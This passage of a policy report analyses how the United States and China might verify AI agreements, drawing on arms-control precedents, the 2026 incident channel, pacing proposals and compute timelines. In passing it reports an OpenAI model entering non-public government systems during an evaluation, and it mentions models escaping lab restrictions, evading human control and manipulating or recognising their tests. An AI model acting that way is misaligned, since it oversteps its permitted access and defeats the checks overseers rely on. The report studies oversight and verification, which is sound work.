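On-site inspectors are a standard part of these plans. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include them and seven include a register of chip locations. Six would use satellites, but only three would repeat declared computations.

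### What past treaties suggest about inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for guidance in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other 95% of the time in treaties between two countries, while an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47% of the time in treaties with more members. International organisations were eight or nine times as likely as individual governments to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data continuously.

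From this they conclude that a worldwide AI treaty should have its own inspection agency, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to demand an inspection when the suspected country has a powerful ally.

For an agreement mainly between the United States and China, the same figures suggest mutual inspection instead. All ten clauses in the database that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A US–Chinese agreement could copy that language and perhaps add a promise not to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment. However, the database records only what governments did, so it cannot show whether another arrangement would have worked better.

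The case for starting with continuous monitoring also depends on what counts as monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras operate inside declared facilities that its inspectors can enter. The proposed AI network would begin with electricity data, export records, information from cloud companies and voluntary reports. These sources are closer to remote observation and declared data than to the monitors at Votkinsk. If taps were placed inside a rival's data centre, someone would still have to visit to check that they were genuine.

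American and Chinese researchers have started to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. That trust could determine which methods are usable, since China might reject a technically excellent tap if it were designed entirely in California. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its official AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

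## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023–2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had also agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the American side, other major military decisions. Neither government had published a commitment to limit AI, declare data about it or let anyone inspect a data centre.

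### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

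The two leaders made more progress in Lima that November. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither side had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It is also nearly impossible to check, because the satellites used to count missile silos can't show whether a person or a program would give the order to fire.

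### Two summits and a new name for AI

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two countries then agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The dialogue opened during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated for the United States and met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune magazine's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

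Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September and approved the dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the results as incremental, and the Chinese statement was only a page long.

The two governments described the AI agreement in almost the same words, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using a term Trump had introduced because he dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence". It also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". When a reporter asked about the difference, its foreign ministry said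 China respected the American wording, according to the Chinese news site Sina.

The wording hardly matters for now, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but it could matter in a binding agreement. Many researchers use the term for a future system far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

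### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what the Americans wanted next. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the dialogue covered only risks and benefits.

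Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the rule more narrowly, as covering only "major" military actions or operations.

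The first version could forbid an air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile, because the system makes a military decision, but the second version probably would not. Neither version defines human involvement, which could mean that an officer approves each target or that an officer approved the whole operation a week earlier. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

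The Chinese accounts do not mention it. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

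Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since official summaries leave out a lot. But China could easily disown a pledge that only the United States has announced. The United States learned this in 1972, when its unilateral declaration against mobile missiles did not bind the Soviet Union.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
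| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing before release and human judgement | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their talks there as the November session. There appeared to be no public report of a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

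### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has publicly defined a serious incident, said who will staff the channel, or explained what a government should do when it receives a warning.

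A recent accident shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have considered the incident too minor to report, since apparently no patient records were exposed. Chinese officials might have thought it was espionage.

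According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for sending a notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those criteria. The numbers are invented. Suppose a Chinese model breaks into an American power company, and American officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Let a be the chance that China would send a notice after a real accident, and b the chance that it would send a false one to cover an attack. After a notice arrives, the chance that the break-in was an accident is

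a / (a + b)

and if no notice arrives, it is

(1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

| Rule for sending notices | a | b | Chance of an accident after a notice | Chance of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% | 46% |

Under the vague rule, honest officials often stay silent because they don't think the incident counts, so neither a notice nor silence moves the Americans' estimate far from 50%. Under the clear rule, a notice is much more reassuring, but silence is more alarming. That alarm would be dangerous if the company responsible had not yet told the Chinese government about the accident. A clear rule for governments would therefore need a matching domestic rule requiring companies to report accidents to their government quickly.

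Staffing is easier to fix. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center operated with a small team, but an AI channel would also need people available at any hour who could judge, in both languages, whether a report was technically plausible.

A duty to respond would be harder to obtain. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. The two countries had the equipment for a call, but the Chinese government did not want to talk while it was angry, which is when a crisis channel is most useful.

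### Where this falls in the US–Soviet sequence

| US–Soviet step | US–Chinese equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Incident channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Duty to report nuclear accidents, 1971 | No published duty or definition |
| Advance notice of some missile launches, 1971 | None |
| Limits on launchers and protection for satellites, 1972 | None |
| Agreed count of weapons, 1979 | None |
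| Inspection of army exercises, 1986 | None |

The channel resembles the hotline more than the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, because it lets the two governments talk without any published duty to report. If the United States and China wrote down which AI incidents they must report, that would be roughly the step the United States and the Soviet Union took in 1971.

The accidents agreement was a by-product of arms talks, whereas the United States and China have no known negotiations on limiting AI. Even if their channel worked perfectly for years, it might not lead to such negotiations.

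Incident notices can be easier to check than notices of training runs, which are hard to verify from outside. If a model breaks into a foreign network, the victim can compare the notice with its own records of the intrusion. Over time, each government could learn whether the other's reports were accurate. This works only for incidents that reach the other country. If a model escaped its restrictions inside a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco and engineers caught it there, the other government would have nothing to compare with the report, and might never know if no report was sent.

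### Safety in parallel

Sheehan argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because it considered this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would talk to improve their safety work and to learn what the other was doing.

The two countries would warn each other about emerging threats and share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with this testing, while Chinese officials have more experience with regulation, including a system that requires companies to register models and have them tested. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

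A government could use a rival's safety advice to build a stronger model. Knowing how to test whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, is close to knowing how to build a model that can. Sheehan would weigh each exchange's safety benefits against the capabilities it adds. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Where a technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

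That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale. A small gain in capability could also matter more to the country that is behind.

Sheehan thinks that without talks, leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety altogether. Long technical conversations could correct that assumption because they usually show whether the other side has thought about the problem. Someone who has never tested for a danger will struggle to discuss the tests in detail. Sheehan does not expect the talks to produce trust in the other side's intentions, since an American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously.

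The plan's weakness is that a government could understand the risks, send excellent scientists to the talks, and still let its companies skip the tests. Sheehan accepts this. He also accepts that the whole approach might prove insufficient, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. They would have no declarations or inspection procedures to start from, because the plan does not require them to prepare any. Chinese model registers might one day supply some declared data, but the Chinese government would first have to agree to share them.

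Others also propose starting small. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this, according to EconoTimes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, favours a phased dialogue on incidents. Officials could begin with accidents that companies have already made public. Each side could state privately whether it would have sent a notice, and any disagreements would show where the channel needs a clearer rule. This would take little effort, though governments might say they would have sent a notice about an old accident and then fail to send one in a new accident.

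Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council on 23 September to begin with small agreements that all countries could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts, which are easier to agree on because they don't restrict anything.

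### Global rules and chips

Trump openly opposes international rules for AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they disagreed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

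Bessent's negotiations show that some arrangements with China are still possible despite Trump's opposition. A channel for warnings leaves American companies free to build what they like, while declared data or limits would restrict them. Bessent has said that keeping the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration that thinks this way has little reason to accept a limit unless it expects the limit to hurt China more than the United States.

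China's main complaint is about American export controls on chips, and loosening them was one of Xi's leading requests in September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to develop their own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute remained unresolved after the meeting.

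The chip controls also make Chinese officials more likely to see safety rules as a way of holding their country back. Pakistan's foreign minister raised this worry at the Security Council, saying safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

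Standards written by American companies would raise the same suspicion. Roytburg points out that the extensive testing favoured by OpenAI and Anthropic would be easiest for a few rich companies to afford. Both sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, while China promotes open ones. A standard that treated open release as unsafe would look to China like protection for its competitors, and some Western companies would agree. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example in favour of openness. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

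Sheehan insists that the United States should not trade chips for safety promises, and should walk away if Chinese officials want only such a trade. He argues that a government making a half-hearted concession will not do the sustained work that safety requires. This is a good reason not to trade chips for vague promises, but it is less convincing for verification, because a government's motives matter less if inspectors can count its chips. Keeping chips and safety separate would also be hard, because Bessent and He have been discussing AI in the same consultations as tariffs and trade.

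The chip dispute could directly obstruct verification. One proposal described earlier would start by checking where exported chips end up, partly to enforce the American controls. Chinese officials have little reason to help with checks that would first be used to stop Chinese companies from getting chips.

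## Whether AI progress leaves time to go step by step

The United States and the Soviet Union took fifteen and a half years to get from the satellite clause of 1972 to the INF Treaty of 1987, but they began the first missile inspections less than seven months after signing it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the United States and China started negotiating in December 2026, they would not have time to repeat the fifteen years before March 2028, but they could negotiate for about eight months and still have seven months to begin inspections.

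### 2028 or 2040

If AI can do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next, models could improve faster than two governments can write rules for them. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028.

Others expect a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

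Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens when AI does the research but the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. Better AI might find ways to get more out of the same chips, which would produce still better AI, until about ten years of progress fitted into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is weak. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

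The 2028 date is for an automated researcher at one company, which is a smaller achievement than the full automation forecast for 2040, but the two dates still work as an early and a late deadline. The table shows when parts of the US–Soviet process would finish if the United States and China started them in December 2026 and took as long as the US and the Soviet Union did.

| US–Soviet interval | Time taken | Would finish | By March 2028? | By 2040? |
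|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline to INF Treaty | 24½ years | Mid-2051 | No | No |
| Satellite clause to INF Treaty | 15½ years | Mid-2042 | No | No |
| START I, signing to entry into force | 40 months | April 2030 | No | Yes |
| Joint Verification Experiment, agreement to treaty in force | 30 months | Mid-2029 | No | Yes |
| Full American INF verification scheme to first inspections | 16 months | April 2028 | Just misses | Yes |
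| INF signing to first inspections | 206 days | June 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Joint Verification Experiment, agreement to first measurement | 11 weeks | February 2027 | Yes | Yes |

The top row is the fairest comparison for the whole sequence, because the US–Chinese incident channel is closer to the 1963 hotline than to anything in SALT I. Repeating the sequence at the same pace would therefore take until a decade after even Erdil's date. But the two superpowers were deadlocked for most of those years, so the total is weak evidence of how long verification has to take. If the deadline is 2040, governments could introduce one measure at a time and spend two or three years on each. A March 2028 deadline would leave time for roughly one negotiation as fast as the INF talks of 1987, and governments would need to start it immediately.

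Some of the technology needed for verification takes longer to develop than the diplomacy. In 2025, Harack and colleagues allowed five years for making rules about data-centre computing verifiable. That work would finish in 2030 at the earliest, which is comfortably in time for a 2040 deadline but too late for a 2028 one.

A median forecast is also a poor deadline, because the event is as likely to come before it as after. The forecast from Erdil, the more sceptical debater, implies an even chance that full automation arrives before 2040. A government that shared his view and had nothing ready until 2029 would be accepting about a one-in-five risk of being too late. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that the world needs a workable plan either way.

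### What the companies' figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of a set of research tasks that would each have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding for inference software, which runs finished models for users. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

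Two measurements can't establish a trend, but if the odds of success kept growing as they did over those seven months, the success rate would rise from 46% to about 92% by March 2028. Even then, an agent that completes nearly every task that takes an afternoon would not be a researcher, because someone would still have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" is a generous word, since people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. But even a rise to half that figure would be very fast for six months.

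It is less clear that automated research is speeding up AI itself. IFP cites Anthropic tests that suggest capabilities are growing faster, but also Epoch AI tests that showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Shortages of data could slow progress, or full automation might only keep it at its present rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That date would leave time for two or three agreements in a row, if diplomats and inspectors worked as fast on each as they did on the INF Treaty in 1987 and 1988.

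The current rate of AI progress is already fast by the standards of arms control. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. If an AI inspectorate took as long to prepare as the INF one did, models would be able to complete tasks twice as long by the time it was ready as they could when the leaders signed the agreement.

### Keeping the order

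The case for keeping the traditional order is that governments can lose a lot by opening sensitive sites before they know what visitors will learn. American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, and in 1987 the United States withdrew its own inspection proposal when it realised how much Soviet inspectors would see. Starting with declarations and notices would let each side find out what it was giving away while risking little.

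Daley explains why this problem could be worse for AI than for missiles. Daley's central claim is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. For example, the United States might ask for detailed records of how Chinese chips ran. The records would reassure American officials but also reveal how Chinese companies train their models, so China might offer a summary instead. Opponents of the agreement in Washington could then use the remaining doubt to demand more records. Meanwhile, better analytical software could let American analysts learn more from the summary than China expected, so China would want to disclose even less.

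This is a good reason to be cautious but a doubtful reason to delay. The other side keeps the data it receives at an early, mild stage, and if analytical tools keep improving, a list of chips and power use that seemed harmless in 2027 could reveal much more in 2030. Moving slowly gives officials time to learn what a measure exposes, but the other side can use that time to extract more from the data it already has.

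Waiting has another cost that the superpowers did not face to the same degree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, the number of chips needed for the same training run in the same time after t years would be

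chips after t years = chips now / 3ᵗ

If the number of chips needed for a given training run fell by two-thirds a year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. Two governments that spent those five years on hotlines, declarations and notices would then have to look for sites small enough to fit in an office. The SS-20 missile made verification harder in the 1970s because it could move, but it did not also get smaller each year.

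Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. The institute's main proposal is strict from the start, but an appendix sets out a gradual route that partly follows the history of arms control:

1. The two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin tracking chips and make limited declarations.
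2. They set up secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and the data centres that run them, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. To reach the full agreement by March 2028, the two governments would have to finish each of the first three stages in five months. In 2026, they took about four months to get from the Beijing summit to approving an incident channel, and by December they had not published a definition of an incident. If the deadline were 2040, each stage could take more than four years.

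Keeping the stages in order is therefore a reasonable plan for someone confident in the later date. Even then, the limits would have to fall as training became more efficient, and the early stages would need to include research on the later ones.

### Running the steps in parallel

Diplomats can negotiate while engineers test equipment and inspectors rehearse. If this preparation starts when the negotiations do, rather than after the signing, the time until inspections begin is the longer of the two periods instead of their sum.

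For the INF Treaty, N was about nine months, counted from the American verification proposal of March 1987, and P was about seven. They ran one after the other and took 16 months. On the same schedule, an AI agreement would finish both just after OpenAI's target date. Running them in parallel would take nine months, ending in September 2027. Saving the full seven months is unrealistic, because inspectors cannot rehearse a rule that negotiators haven't written. But the Americans needed an agency, translators, aircraft and a list of bases whatever the treaty's final wording, and they could have started on those sooner.

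Working in parallel saves less time when one task takes much longer than the other. If the technology for checking computations takes five years to develop, negotiating a treaty quickly won't make it ready sooner. The research has to start early, and governments have to choose something simpler to verify in the meantime, such as the number of chips at each site.

The Joint Verification Experiment is the best precedent, because the two governments learned what the equipment would reveal before they committed to using it. An AI version could begin at a purpose-built data centre that holds no commercial secrets. The existing pilots on racks of chips are a first step toward this.

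*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, applied a similar approach to diplomacy. Before the September talks, it proposed five results to pursue together: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine AI security threat, regular working-group meetings, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement about losing control of it. The two governments agreed on the channel and on further talks.

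The think tank argues that the talks need self-interest rather than mutual trust. Its example is the Chinese Communist Party, which wants above all to stay in power. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule, and the party probably worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model than about a Chinese one doing so. If so, Chinese officials have a selfish reason to ask what American companies are doing to prevent such a release.

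That gets officials to meet, but it may not lead to inspections of data centres. The US and Soviet governments had already decided to go further when they agreed to the 1988 experiment. A US–Chinese rehearsal could show that an inspection is safe and workable, but one of the governments might still refuse to allow it.

### Starting with strict verification

The main agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would skip the gradual stages. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could replace some of the visits.

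The limit of 16 chips looks extreme, but the arithmetic explains it. With the same assumptions as the earlier examples, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size would take

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

to reach the banned level, although it could reach the monitored level in about 18 days. Five years would give other governments a fair chance of discovering it. After two more years of efficiency gains, however, the same cluster could match the banned model's abilities in less than seven months. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods, with interviews and protection for whistleblowers to help enforce the ban.

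The argument for such haste is that a late agreement would have to control much more. If a model that can automate AI research already exists, governments must monitor how everyone uses it as well as what they train. By then, more chips will also have spread, and states may have built secret data centres.

Inspectors can do some of the verification without new technology. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide by working beside a laboratory's staff, questioning them and examining the machines. This is plausible for laboratories that inspectors can enter, but it does not help with sites they don't know about.

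Detailed inspection rules would also go out of date quickly if AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect. INF inspectors waited almost 18 months for their detailed procedures. After a similar wait, procedures for an AI agreement might describe an obsolete way of training models. To address this, the draft would let officials change technical thresholds quickly while keeping its basic purpose hard to amend. It also schedules a full review every three years, which its writers admit may not be often enough.

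Even deciding when to inspect is difficult. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, compare AI with uranium enrichment. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb, and visit at shorter intervals. Nobody has an equally good way to predict when more computing will produce a dangerous ability, and a finished computation leaves no physical trace on the chip. Permanent inspectors avoid the scheduling problem but see more of the owner's secrets.

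Politics is a harder obstacle than any of these. Daley considers a modest bargain in which each side gets warning of the other's large training runs but neither accepts a cap. It appeals to both governments only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expects a lasting monopoly would give away its advantage by accepting monitoring, though the country behind would welcome it. Nuclear arms control rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, but the leader in an AI race may not see the contest that way.

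The country in second place has its own objection to strict limits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently behind. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and offer to drop the threat in return for a mutual slowdown. China would then compare the deal with being throttled instead of with an open race.

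Threats did produce quick inspections in Iraq, Libya and Syria, but none of those countries could threaten the United States in return, as China can. American chip controls are already a form of throttling, and so far they have made Chinese officials more suspicious of safety rules. A threat would work only if Chinese leaders believed Washington would lift the controls after a deal, and many American supporters of the controls would oppose lifting them.

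Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should outweigh both. A leader who believed this would have a reason to accept limits while ahead. Scher and colleagues thought that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and the agreements of 2026 suggest that neither is yet. Strict verification could in principle meet the early deadline, since inspectors could start counting chips within months, but it depends on both governments changing their minds at least as much as Gorbachev did.

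### Tools that need little trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating is backwards. Dong points out that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, and thinks the most useful next step is to build technical systems that make trust less necessary.

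Some of the verification would take place before a model's release, through tests that outsiders can repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to design the tests together, because Chinese officials suspect that standards written around the closed models of American companies serve those companies' interests.

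The earlier example of mild and demanding tests supports part of this, because each side learns something from the first day if the record would expose cheating.

Dong does not expect verification to remove politics from AI. Governments would still argue over where to set limits and who supplies the test data. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so checks have to continue after a certificate is issued.

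Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman proposes a pact in which the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. The signs could include AI doing much more of its own research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If they appeared before safeguards were ready, specified work would slow or stop.

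Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect and asks only that cheating be detectable and costly enough to make compliance the better choice. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat in time, G the gain from cheating successfully and L the loss from being caught. Cheating is a bad bet when

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate must exceed 90%, and at 99 times it must exceed 99%. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive and permanent lead would be close to the last case. Wagman's pact is therefore easier to enforce early, when a violation would bring only a modest advantage.

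The warning signs need careful definition too. Anthropic's 26% is the kind of figure the pact would use, and a company could lower it by having an engineer sign off on each of Claude's decisions. In an August 2026 post, which the Center for American Progress treats as a signal of Beijing's conditions, China Central Television asked that genuine security threats be distinguished from technological competition and that any rules bind American companies equally. Officials could start work on both points without new equipment.

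This approach runs short of time in developing and installing equipment. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, monitor the data passing through, and block computations that break agreed rules. An authorised group of countries could update the rules to help them keep up with changes in AI. The processor would keep the owner's information on site and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. They regard it as feasible, but it is a design for future chips, and the millions already in use don't have it. They also warn that the most private kind of cryptographic proof, which reveals only that a statement is true, still requires a very large amount of computation for AI.

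The processor also would not remove the need for inspectors at the beginning. Scher and colleagues observe that an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install new software on them. Somebody must find the chips and confirm that the devices are genuine before tools can replace trust in what the chips are doing. Baker's plan for a small first system has the same requirement.

### Whether a slowdown could buy time

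In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the methods. IFP suggests one definition of pacing, in which governments set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would move people and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing models, so AI could still improve quickly in other respects.

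In September, the head of Anthropic went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, then joint action by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks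 and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only two to three days for the six-week delay, but thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

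The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by about two months. That estimate is generous because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Two months is less than a third of the time between the INF signing and the first inspections. It would be just enough to cover the gap between March 2028 and the end of 16 months of negotiation and preparation, but the uncertainty in the forecast is much larger than that gap.

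Competition would make it hard for one country to sustain a longer slowdown alone. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. That would be nearly enough time to prepare inspectors, if diplomats had already finished negotiating. For anything longer, the United States would need China to slow down too, and Wagman points out that neither side can sensibly do that without some confidence that the other has. The two governments would need verification to get that confidence, but they might have to slow down first to have time to set it up.

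Lifland would break the circle by having the United States pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. By Kydd's reasoning about reassurance, a pause is convincing because it would hurt a country that meant to race. But China would have to be able to see the pause, and an idle data centre can look much like a busy one from outside. Inviting foreign experts to confirm that the research had stopped would make the pause more persuasive, and would also be a first inspection.

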